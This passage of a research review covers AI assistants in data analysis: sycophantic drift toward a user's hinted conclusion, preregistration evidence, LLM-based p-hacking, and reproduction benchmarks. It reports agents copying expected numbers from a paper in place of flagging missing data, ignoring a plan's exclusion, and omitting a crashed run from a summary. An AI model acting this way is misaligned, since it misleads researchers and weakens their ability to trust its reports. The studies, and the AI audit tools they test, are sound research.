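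### Whether better models resist pressure

Allen and Peterson (2026) tested fourteen models in *Intelligence Without Integrity* and found that the frontier models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under a motivated framing. They distinguish intelligence from integrity. A model has intelligence if it can reach the correct conclusion from data, and integrity if its conclusion stays the same when someone adds an irrelevant cue about the desired result.

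The task was to work out how hospital mergers affected the prices of medical procedures. Allen and Peterson generated data for 50 hospitals with six clinical departments each. Eighteen of the hospitals merged and 32 did not. Difference-in-differences was a suitable method because it compares the change in prices at the merged hospitals with the change at the others over the same period.

Allen and Peterson built in an effect that began after a delay and differed between subgroups. An analyst could therefore miss or understate it in several plausible ways, such as by concentrating on the first months after the merger or averaging affected and unaffected departments together. Since they had created the data, they knew the true effect and could tell whether a cue moved a model away from it. That check isn't possible with the real immigration data, because nobody knows the true effect there.

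Greater capability might make a model more likely to choose a method because it gives the result the user wants. An analyst needs to know more than one method to have such a choice, and a skilled analyst can find a justification for each of several. More capable models may also be better at working out what a user hopes to hear, and training on human ratings may reward them for supplying it. The opposing argument is that a capable model should be better at telling evidence from irrelevant cues and should hold better-founded conclusions. Allen and Peterson treated the question as open before running the experiment.

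Some trade-off between accuracy and stability could also arise from arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time under a neutral prompt has many correct conclusions to lose, whereas one that is right 20% of the time has few. A weak model may therefore look stable because most of its conclusions were already wrong, though the stronger model's instability could still do harm.

The experiment dates from February 2026, so its ranking of models is already old, but its practical warning still applies. A high score on an ordinary benchmark is no evidence that a model's conclusions will stay the same when it is given a hint about the desired answer, because such benchmarks don't test for this.

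### Why a stated belief moved some agents and not others

The findings on explicit instructions broadly agree, although Codex mostly resisted such instructions in one experiment. The findings on stated beliefs conflict. Miao and colleagues found that stated beliefs shifted their agents' results, but Alizadeh and colleagues, using the same immigration surveys, found no shift in the average estimates.

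One possible reason is that the studies used different models. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and saw similar gaps with GPT-5.4, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues used the later Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gunsilius and colleagues, who tested still newer models, report that the latest generation appears robust to steering by persona. This is consistent with developers gradually training the weakness away, but only partly, since Opus 4.7 ignored a belief and then followed an instruction, and the newest models still found significant effects in data that had none.

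But the model version can't explain why the gap in Miao and colleagues' own experiment was almost absent in the first round and grew over the next nine. The model, data and beliefs stayed the same throughout, and only the results the agents had already seen changed, so the growing gap is the best evidence that repeated search matters.

The number of analyses is a less convincing explanation. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, about half the 100 that Miao and colleagues required but still plenty of opportunity for a belief to have an effect. The order of work may matter more. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a research design as part of each run, while Miao and colleagues' agents had to go back to their results nine times and plan further analyses.

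The gap had already opened before the agent was forced to choose a single final result, and forcing that choice widened it. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, which would hide any favouritism towards particular results. The verdict was the closest thing to a final choice in their experiment. Under the belief prompt, the number of supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance. But an experiment with 20 runs per condition would usually miss a true rise from 10% to 25%, so it doesn't show that beliefs have no effect on verdicts.

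Another difference, which may matter as much as the others, is that Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the anti-immigration belief. In Miao and colleagues' collection of specifications for this question, 71% gave a negative estimate, so an agent that expects a negative effect will usually find one straight away and have little reason to keep looking, while an agent that expects a positive effect has to search. If most of the drift comes from agents whose early results contradict their expectations, an experiment with only the anti-immigration belief would tend to miss it.

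The way a user expresses a belief could matter too. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model's answer is. The study looked at general conversation rather than data analysis, but the personas in these experiments also differed in wording.

The best-supported explanation is that a belief has little effect on a single pass and more when an agent can repeatedly react to its own results. A proper test would give the same model both beliefs and vary only the number of rounds and the final choice. A researcher writing a plan doesn't need to wait for that experiment, because a plan with one fixed specification leaves the agent no later rounds in which to react to its results.

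### A fixed model with an open verdict

Such a plan can still leave the conclusion to the assistant. Suppose the minimum-wage researcher fixes the population, the outcome and the model, and the assistant runs exactly that analysis. It estimates that teenage employment fell by 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 0.4%. The assistant could report that there is no significant evidence of job losses, that the best estimate points to job losses, or that the study rules out a fall of more than about 3%. All three statements are accurate, but if the user has hinted at the answer they want, the assistant may well choose the one that matches.

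A decision rule in the plan removes that freedom. For example, the claim of job losses could count as supported if the whole interval lies below zero, contradicted if the interval excludes any fall of 1% or more, and unresolved otherwise. The result above would be unresolved. The unresolved category prevents two errors that pressure encourages when data are weak: treating a hint of an effect as support, and treating the lack of a significant effect as proof that there is none.

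If the analysis produces several estimates, the rule also has to specify which ones count and how to combine them. Otherwise, the assistant can choose among the composite score, the number of significant outcomes and the number of minus signs after seeing which one gives the desired answer. Claude Code's behaviour also suggests that the assistant that writes the report should not be the one to apply the rule. Before the analysis runs, the researcher can write a few lines of code that compare the interval with the two thresholds and print the verdict at the top of the results.

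## What does fixing the analysis plan in advance achieve?

A plan written in advance limits how many tests a hypothesis has a chance to pass. When no effect exists, each independent test at the 5% level has a 0.95 probability of being non-significant, so the chance of at least one false positive in *k* tests is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

Specifications run on the same data usually overlap, which makes the chance of at least one false positive smaller than it would be for independent tests. Two regressions that differ by one control variable share a sample and an outcome, so they tend to come out significant together, and the second adds less than a full extra chance of a false positive. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and tests each of them and their average. At least one of the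 three tests gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests.

They also simulated other liberties that researchers commonly take, using 15,000 samples of random data that contained no effect. The basic design compared two groups of 20 people.

| What the researcher is free to do | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
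| Test after 20 people per group, then add 10 per group and test again if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each liberty looks minor, but together they raise the false-positive rate as much as picking the best of about 18 independent tests. Simmons and colleagues also produced an impossible result with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who had heard the instrumental (*p* = 0.040).

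Naming one primary test in the plan brings *k* back to 1. If the plan lists five hypotheses of equal standing, *k* is 5, and the chance of at least one false positive is 23% if the tests are independent. Requiring *p* ≤ 0.01 for each test brings that chance back to about 5%. No plan removes the remaining 5%, and these figures cover only false positives that arise by chance. A biased comparison will give a biased answer even if it is planned in advance and run only once.

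### Registration without a detailed plan

Many registrations leave most of the analysis choices open. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. The main registry for economics trials asks for an outline of the study and lets researchers attach a full analysis plan. Of the 314 articles, 83 came from trials registered before they ended, and 44 of those had a plan attached.

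P-hacking should leave a surplus of results just past the significance threshold, since researchers trying to reach it tend to stop once they do. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared how many results fell just above and just below the 5% threshold. Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of results on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower for those with an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much journals favour significant results. A significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the trial was registered without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely when it was registered with one.

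That is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers themselves chose whether to write a plan, the difference did not appear at the 10% threshold, and trials with plans did not look significantly better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues also describe this part of their work as exploratory.

They found that some of the registrations rule out little. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Other registrations named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather than a specific one such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". A researcher who registers "health outcomes" can test blood pressure, hospital visits and self-rated health, report whichever gives a favorable result, and truthfully say that the outcome was registered.

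### Who checks the plan

The results of comparisons between registered and unregistered studies in other fields differ widely. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports-science articles from 2024. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, looked at parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. That field has a registry whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and almost always ask for revisions.

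Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, studied Registered Reports, the strictest arrangement. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals now offer the format, and researchers may make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

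| Comparison | Kind of registration | Hypotheses supported, unregistered | Hypotheses supported, registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary, psychology | 68% | 69% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Any, sports science | 56.7% | 45.5% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Plans reviewed by the registry, parapsychology | 46.6% | 16% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports, psychology | 96% | 44% |

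The teams counted hypotheses differently, so percentages can't be compared between rows. The gap within each row is more informative, and it is much wider where someone outside the research team checked the plan. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration works because of this outside scrutiny. The Registered Report figures also reflect the journal's promise to publish, which means that disappointing results appear that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers were not randomly assigned to register, so those who did may have been more careful. The registered studies in van den Akker and colleagues' sample were also typically larger, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in the unregistered studies.

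Parapsychology is an unusually useful test case because, if psychic abilities do not exist, every supported hypothesis is a false positive, and about 5% of hypotheses should be supported by chance. The reviewed registry brought the share of supported hypotheses down from 46.6% to 16%, still about three times what chance would give. Wiseman and Watt mention two possible reasons. Some experiments may have let participants pick up information through the ordinary senses, which no analysis plan can fix. Results are also missing from 13 of the 53 registered confirmatory studies, as eight had not yet reported and researchers had abandoned five.

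Registration is older in medicine, where Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Null results became more common after that, as registration became standard, but treatments and trial methods were also changing.

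### Departures from the plan

A detailed plan helps only if the researchers follow it or say where they didn't. *Comparing dream to reality* (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* against their plans. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that 28% of papers had kept to the plan or reported all their changes. Among the registered sports-science papers that stated a hypothesis, 69% had registered a different hypothesis or none.

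Clinical trials have this problem too, despite their long experience with analysis plans. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (2014) brought together three studies that compared the analysis methods given in different documents from the same trials. The share of trials with a discrepancy ranged from 3 of 42 in one study to 7 of 8 in another. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) found unexplained changes even among trials published in six leading medical journals.

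Many researchers worry instead that a plan will stop them from making sensible changes. In *Registered report* (2023), a survey of psychologists, 54% of those who had never preregistered a study were concerned about losing flexibility. The concern is reasonable, because more people than expected may drop out of a trial, or a variable may turn out to be unusable, and sticking to the plan would then be poor statistics. But preregistration allows changes as long as the researcher reports and explains them. Van den Akker and colleagues did this in their own study. They had planned to count hypotheses that predicted no effect, but realised that this made the comparison unfair and left them out. They reported the result both ways (*p* = 0.96 and *p* = 0.98), so readers can see that the change made no difference.

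In the same survey, 17% of researchers with experience of preregistration said that departing from a plan had made their study look less credible, which gives researchers a reason not to disclose changes. Disclosure also can't restore the 5% guarantee if the researcher made the change after seeing the results. When researchers can foresee a problem, it is better to put the response in the plan. For example, the minimum-wage researcher could write that if more than a tenth of the wage records lack an age, the analysis will use all workers instead of teenagers.

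### What to add when an AI takes part

An ordinary analysis plan does not specify which model to use or how to word the prompt. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much those choices can matter in experiments where AI models take the place of human participants. The example tests for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications.

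On the scale Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The AI results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report "consistent" human-like anchoring, or pick others and report none. Part of this spread may be real, since different models can have different biases and a distant anchor may work differently from a near one. But readers who see only the chosen results can't tell how much of it is real.

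Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments covers the choices an ordinary plan omits. Most of these choices also matter when an AI assistant analyses data.

| Item | What to write in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact identifier and the dates of use | Switching models after a disappointing result |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system messages and examples | Rewording until the expected answer appears |
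| Settings | Randomness, limits on time and length, tools, memory | Tuning the set-up towards one answer |
| Failed responses | What counts as a failure, how many retries, and what happens then | Retrying only the unwelcome answers |
| Number of runs | How many, and how to combine them | Reporting the best run |
| Stopping rule | When to stop, whatever the results so far | Stopping at the first significant result |
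| Earlier trials | How many prompts and models the researcher tried first | Presenting a tuned prompt as a first attempt |

The product name is not enough for the first item, because a company can change a model's behavior without renaming it. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs for the same reason.

The number of runs matters more with an assistant than with a human statistician, because rerunning an assistant takes little effort. A plan could require five runs and treat the median estimate as the result, with all five in the appendix. The researcher would then stop after five completed runs, even if the first gave the result they hoped for.

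Vaccaro cites an argument by the economists Horton and colleagues (2023) that preregistration made sense when experiments were expensive, but has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense used to discourage people from trying every version and no longer does.

The reply is right about the danger, but when experiments are easy to run, fixing the plan in advance is also less effective. In a conventional study, the researcher can't analyse data that don't exist yet. With a released model, a researcher can try fifty prompts, register the one that worked and then present a repeat run as the first. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their earlier trials and confirm that data collection hasn't begun, which helps honest researchers but relies on self-reporting.

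### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found a way to make the test depend on something that doesn't exist yet. Their protocol is for studies in which a language model produces the data, for instance by labelling thousands of documents. It has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as needed.
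2. The researcher registers all of it, together with a rule for which future models will qualify.
3. The researcher waits until a company releases a qualifying model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first such model, and that result counts.

The rule in the second step has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might specify the model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and what to do if a company launches a new family. With a vaguer rule, the researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable.

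Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have been lower about half the time.

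They then took the role of a researcher who wants to find AI-written reviews, or to show that a diet programme worked. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or put the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They checked whether each successful hack would also have worked on the next model released.

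The hack usually failed on the next model. It failed in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 with the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the last model before registration, only one still worked on Grok 4.20.

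The diary experiment mostly shows that lucky results tend not to recur. With 100 pairs, a model that tossed a coin for each would reach 53% about 31% of the time. If every hack had been pure luck, the next model would have failed to repeat about 69% of them, which is close to what happened. Statistical significance would have required 59%, and only two of the diary results reached that. The experiment is still useful because p-hacking often works by selecting lucky results, but it is weaker evidence about prompts that push many models in the same direction.

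Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to get around preregistration. When researchers registered whichever combination had worked best on the current model, or most often on past ones, preregistration still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least 50% when the study was restricted to one company's models, though this figure is based on small numbers. A researcher could also register several plans privately and publish only one that works. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over and the plans are independent, five secret registrations give a 79% chance (1 − 0.73⁵) that at least one hack will. Registries can make this harder by flagging near-duplicates and eventually making every plan public.

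The drawbacks look modest. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real difference between the days, a measurement with the next model confirmed it about as often as a second measurement with the original model did. The median wait for a qualifying model would have been about ten days. Using a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search for a new hack as soon as the model came out. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one hack.

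The protocol is less useful when the AI is an agent analysing an existing dataset. If the plan fixes a single specification, every competent model should return the same estimate, so a new model only checks the coding. If the plan leaves some choices to the agent, waiting for the next model prevents the researcher from rewording the prompt until the agent makes the choices the researcher wants. But it doesn't help if the researcher has already tried twenty specifications on the data and registered the best one, because a new model will find the same pattern in the same data. Protecting against that requires data the researcher hasn't seen, such as next year's employment figures.

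## How faithfully does an assistant carry out a method it is given?

Alizadeh and colleagues tested how closely Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published estimates with different amounts of guidance about the method. The estimates were 72 coefficients from a 2014 article by Brady and Finnigan on immigration and support for social policy. The 73 human teams had begun by replicating the same article. The agents worked at five levels of information. At the lowest, they had the data and little more than the research question. The next three levels added the statistical model, then the published results, then the original code. The highest gave them everything, including web access.

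Both agents reproduced all 72 coefficients when they had the original code. Without the code, at the lowest level of guidance, Codex got the significance marker, odds ratio and *z*-score all exactly right for 1.1% of the coefficients, and Claude Code for fewer than 1%. They got the sign and significance right much more often, for 78% (Codex) and 69% (Claude Code). Alizadeh and colleagues describe this level both as the research question alone and as the methods text, so it is unclear how much written guidance the agents had. When the agents were given the regression model but not the code, agreement on sign and significance rose to 98% for Codex and 93% for Claude Code, but Codex matched the exact odds ratio for only 58% of the coefficients and Claude Code for 17%.

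Agreement to three decimal places is a strict standard. Brady and Finnigan used the statistics program Stata, while some runs used Python, which can give a slightly different third decimal for the same model. That would help explain why, when Codex also had the published results, two of five runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the numbers and two reproduced almost none. The differences in who was in the sample are more serious than those in the third decimal, which are no cause for concern.

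### Four choices that only the code contained

Alizadeh and colleagues traced the persistent errors mainly to four choices that Brady and Finnigan made in their code but did not mention in the article or its supplement.

| Choice | What the programmer has to settle |
|---|---|
| Missing income | In the 1996 survey, 999,996 in the income column means "no answer". If nobody removes it, a refusal becomes an income of nearly a million. |
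| Self-employment | People outside the labour force could count as not self-employed, or as missing, in which case they drop out of the sample. |
| Education | The 1996 and 2006 surveys used different codes, which have to fit into the same three categories. |
| Reference country | A model with an indicator for each country has to leave one country out. |

Different runs settled these questions differently, and the sample for a single outcome varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. A normal methods section would include only the statement that the model adjusts for income, employment and education. But if the programmer treats self-employment as missing for everyone without a job, the analysis drops pensioners, and this data-cleaning step changes the estimand to support for pensions among people of working age.

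Of the four choices, missing income and self-employment are the more likely sources of drift. The agents' instructions included a mapping for the education codes, which should have left little to guess, and changing the reference country normally alters only the country coefficients. A more capable model would presumably notice that 999,996 is not an income, but it could not know how Brady and Finnigan had treated pensioners when coding self-employment.

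An assistant could ask. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, built 1,420 analysis problems in which a simulated user would answer questions about the method, but only if the assistant asked. One problem was about whether the ratings of low-budget horror films depend on their budgets. The expected correlation, −0.126, required counting films that cost less than $1 million as low-budget, a threshold that appeared in neither the question nor the article behind it. Newer models solved more of these problems and did so in shorter conversations. That is convenient for the user, but an assistant that picks a threshold without asking has chosen part of the method. (The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.)

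### Running code that already exists

Supplying the code removes those choices, but the agent still has to get it to run. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this with SocSci-Repro-Bench, 221 tasks from 54 papers with their original data and code. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, they kept only results that were identical across three manual runs, so a wrong answer was the agent's error.

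Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1%. Small error rates add up over a whole paper. If each result has a 93.4% chance of being right, a paper with four results is entirely right about 76% of the time. Claude Code got every result right for 78% of the papers and Codex for 36%.

Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the original researcher's computer. A user would notice those failures, but would have had no warning that about a quarter of the answers Codex did produce were wrong.

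The ten impossible tasks lacked the necessary data or code, and the correct response was to report that. Both agents did so every time. When the published paper was added to the folder, Claude Code failed to report the problem in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3, and the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead. A researcher who wants an independent calculation should therefore keep earlier estimates of the same quantity out of the agent's folder.

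### Working from a methods section

Most research plans resemble a methods section more than a program. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in the paper's tables. Agents then had to fill in the tables from the description and the data, without seeing the paper or its code.

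The agents' coefficients had the right sign between 75% and 91% of the time, depending on the agent. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. For the best agent, more than 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 of the original standard errors from the original estimates, which is roughly the original margin of error. But when the researchers reran two of the agents on 20 of the papers, the coefficients differed by more than that margin in 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs, even though the description, data and agent were the same.

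Kohler and colleagues used another AI agent to trace the errors. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their methods incompletely or inaccurately, and the next largest to the agents that carried out the methods. These shares are approximate, since human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 attributions. In one case, the paper did not mention that its dataset coded Democrats as 200, and one agent wrongly assumed the code was 100 while another assumed 200.

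Stronger agents made fewer errors of this kind because they more often guessed correctly what the original researchers had done. A correct guess gives the right number even when the description leaves out details, so a successful run is weak evidence that a plan is complete.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and a specific claim from each of 180 studies, and varied how much of the original paper it saw. The assistant recovered 24% of the original effects to within 0.05 standard deviations when it had the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. With the full paper, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies.

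These results do not show that written methods are useless. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the researchers used data from a later replication, so even perfect instructions might not have reproduced the original estimate. The assistant was also free to make its own choices where the paper was vague. Still, the methods sections evidently did little to constrain the estimate. Human analysts who reanalysed 82 of the same studies came within the same margin in 28% of them, compared with 40% for the assistant, but the analysts may have been testing their own specifications.

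### Working from a full analysis plan

The closest test of a frozen plan is in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and compared its work with a published analysis. In nine runs, the agent wrote its own plan from a stated aim and carried it out. In another nine, it received a detailed plan covering the model, the variables, the eyes to include and the results to report. In nine more, it only proposed research questions.

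| Stage | How the agent did |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, which reviewers rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | All nine plans used a suitable statistical framework, but some left out details |
| Selecting eyes for the first outcome | Seven of nine runs with their own plan lost the same 184 eyes; seven of eight completed runs with the supplied plan had the right number |
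| Estimating median times to each outcome | Nearly identical across all 17 completed runs |
| Fitting the regression | All eight completed runs with the supplied plan included a variable it excluded |
| Copying results into text | Accurate in nearly all runs |
| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 summaries were fully satisfactory and 2 had clinically important errors |

The supplied plan largely corrected the selection of eyes. The earlier mistake was confusing "more than" with "at least" in a boundary condition, and the plan specified which to use.

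The regression error is harder to excuse because the plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why. The agent built the data structure the plan described but included the injection count anyway. (A note to the results table describes the fault differently, as a failure to let the count vary over time.) In four runs this barely affected the main estimate, a hazard ratio of 1.434, which measures how much sooner eyes with better starting vision reached good vision. In the other four, the estimate was 12% to 15% too low. A researcher who checked only whether the estimate looked reasonable would have accepted the first four.

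One run used Python where the published analysis used R, and split the follow-up records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by how soon an event occurs, from 0.749 to 0.867, which made the faulty analysis look better. The same run also reversed the direction of an effect, which the agent called paradoxical and reported with confidence. In a different run, the script crashed, and the agent summarised a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

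A good plan does not guarantee good code. When the agent wrote its own plans, the two most detailed ones were followed by two of the worst analyses, and the vaguest one was followed by the most accurate selection of eyes. Nine runs are too few to establish a pattern.

Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the boundary error either, since all six runs in the chat and coding modes made it. Averaging more runs does not remove an error that most of them share. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, a 2026 study of repeated analyses, similarly found that when models got a reappointment rate wrong, their estimates were nearly always too low.

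### Following a plan of its own

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared what their agents planned with what the agents ran when they tested the immigration hypothesis themselves. To count the specifications a plan implied, the researchers multiplied its number of outcomes by its number of immigration measures, so a plan with seven outcomes and three measures implied 21.

| | Average number planned | Number run, relative to plan |
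|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 2.6 times |
| Codex | 18.6 | About the same |

Codex's average misleadingly suggests that it follows its plans most closely. Three of its runs delivered only two specifications each, although every plan implied at least 14, and another run delivered 58. Claude Code delivered more specifications than its plan implied in every run. Some of the extra specifications may have been planned, because most of its plans also listed robustness checks, such as re-estimating the model without each country in turn, and the implied count, which is calculated by multiplication, doesn't include those.

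The counts also can't show whether the assistant ran the planned specifications. Extra analyses become a problem when the assistant can present one of them as the main result, as it could when the same researchers told it to find support for the hypothesis.

### Tools that compare the work with the plan

Few people check a finished study against its plan line by line. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool that compares a study's registration with the published paper, and argues that researchers may be unaware of their own departures from the plan because checking is so laborious. Because the tool compares only these two texts, it would not detect the change if an assistant added the injection count to the model but described the model as originally planned.

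In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) put a check earlier in the process. Their system of AI agents, developed by the company Explore Science, ran psychology studies with 288 online participants. One agent wrote the preregistration, a second checked that the data analysis plan agreed with it, and a third then wrote the code. This check can catch a plan that departs from the preregistration, but not code that departs from the plan.

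Another AI can check the code by reading it, with mixed results. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave an AI auditor 110 programs with known faults and 150 correct ones, each with its specification. After eight readings, it had flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. On scientific code, it flagged 73% of the faulty steps but also 36% of the correct ones, even after Dong reworded the task to reduce false alarms.

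Dong then looked at 57 faulty programs that none of the first three groups of auditors had flagged. Two AI raters judged that the specification for 44 of them did not settle what the program should do. They made this judgement after the fact, but it points to a problem also seen in the immigration study, which is that auditors can't compare code with a decision nobody wrote down.

Ordinary programmed checks are more dependable within their limits. Dong tested one that traced every number in a report back to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the report, results file and log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) combines the two approaches for tables from clinical trials. A language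 model can help match labels that differ in wording, while programmed rules determine whether the numbers agree. In a test with varied labels, using the model raised the share of items found from 59% to 99%.

The injection count would have been easy to catch this way. A few lines of code can compare the variables in the fitted model with a list in the plan and stop if they differ. The extra rows in the Python analysis are harder to catch, because the check needs the correct number of rows, and outside an experiment nobody has a reference answer to take it from.

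### How much detail is enough

The answer depends on what has to come out the same. In the immigration study, a stated regression model was enough to get the sign and significance right more than nine times in ten. To get the same number every time, the plan has to settle everything the code settles. Much of the missing detail is mundane:

| Ordinary wording | What it leaves open | One wording that settles it |
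|---|---|---|
| Adjust for household income | What to do with non-answers | Treat 999,996 as missing and drop the respondent |
| Adjust for self-employment | How to code people without jobs | Count people outside the labour force as not self-employed |
| Compare Democrats with other voters | Which code means Democrat | Democrat means party code 200 |
| Include teenagers | Which ages, and on what date | Aged 13 to 19 inclusive on the survey date |
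| Injection count may be included | Whether to include it | Use exactly the listed variables and no others |

Wu and colleagues likewise advise against using "may", "consider" and "if appropriate", and recommend naming the programming language and any tests of the model's assumptions. Their agents did not test those assumptions unprompted, but did so in 17 of 18 runs when told to. Wu and colleagues also suggest giving a reason for each exclusion, although the plan their agents did not follow already gave reasons. A complete list of variables is probably safer than a prohibition, because a program can enforce the list.

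Specifying a method in this much detail takes time and knowledge of the data. A researcher can't write a rule for the income value 999,996 without having read the codebook or looked at the income column. The researcher therefore has to inspect the data before freezing the plan, preferably with the outcome hidden so that the inspection can't influence the choice of method. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample came with an average of 5,599 lines of code. Describing every decision in that much code in prose would be impractical, so at some point it is easier to freeze the code itself.

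Having to write or check the code reduces what a researcher gains by delegating. If the researcher writes the code, the assistant only has to run it. If the assistant writes it, the researcher has to read it before seeing any results, and Wu and colleagues warn that line-by-line checking takes substantial time. Skipping the check saves that time but leaves the assistant's unreported choices in the code.

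A test of a plan that takes less work is to have two programmers implement it separately and compare the samples and variables they construct, all while the outcome is still hidden. Clinical trials already use independent programming as a quality check. One of the two programmers can be an AI assistant, but the other should be a person or a different model, since runs of the same model may share a mistake. Where the two versions differ, either a programmer has made an error or the plan has a gap, and the researcher can fix either problem before seeing the outcome.

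## Have workflows that separate the two been tested, and did errors fall?

Researchers have tested two complete workflows that take part of the job away from the AI, and both let through far fewer flawed findings than the alternatives. However, neither workflow had a person choose the whole method and leave only the implementation to the AI. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which errors the experimenters looked for and how they counted them.

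### Human gates and fixed scripts

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system called Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research (HLER). A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, suggests research questions, criticises ways of answering them and drafts the paper. Fixed R scripts build the dataset and run the estimates. The workflow stops three times for a person to select the research question, review the identification strategy and decide whether the paper is fit to publish. (An identification strategy is the argument for treating a comparison as evidence of cause and effect, such as comparing regions that raised the minimum wage with similar regions that didn't.) The person makes the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates and the third afterwards.

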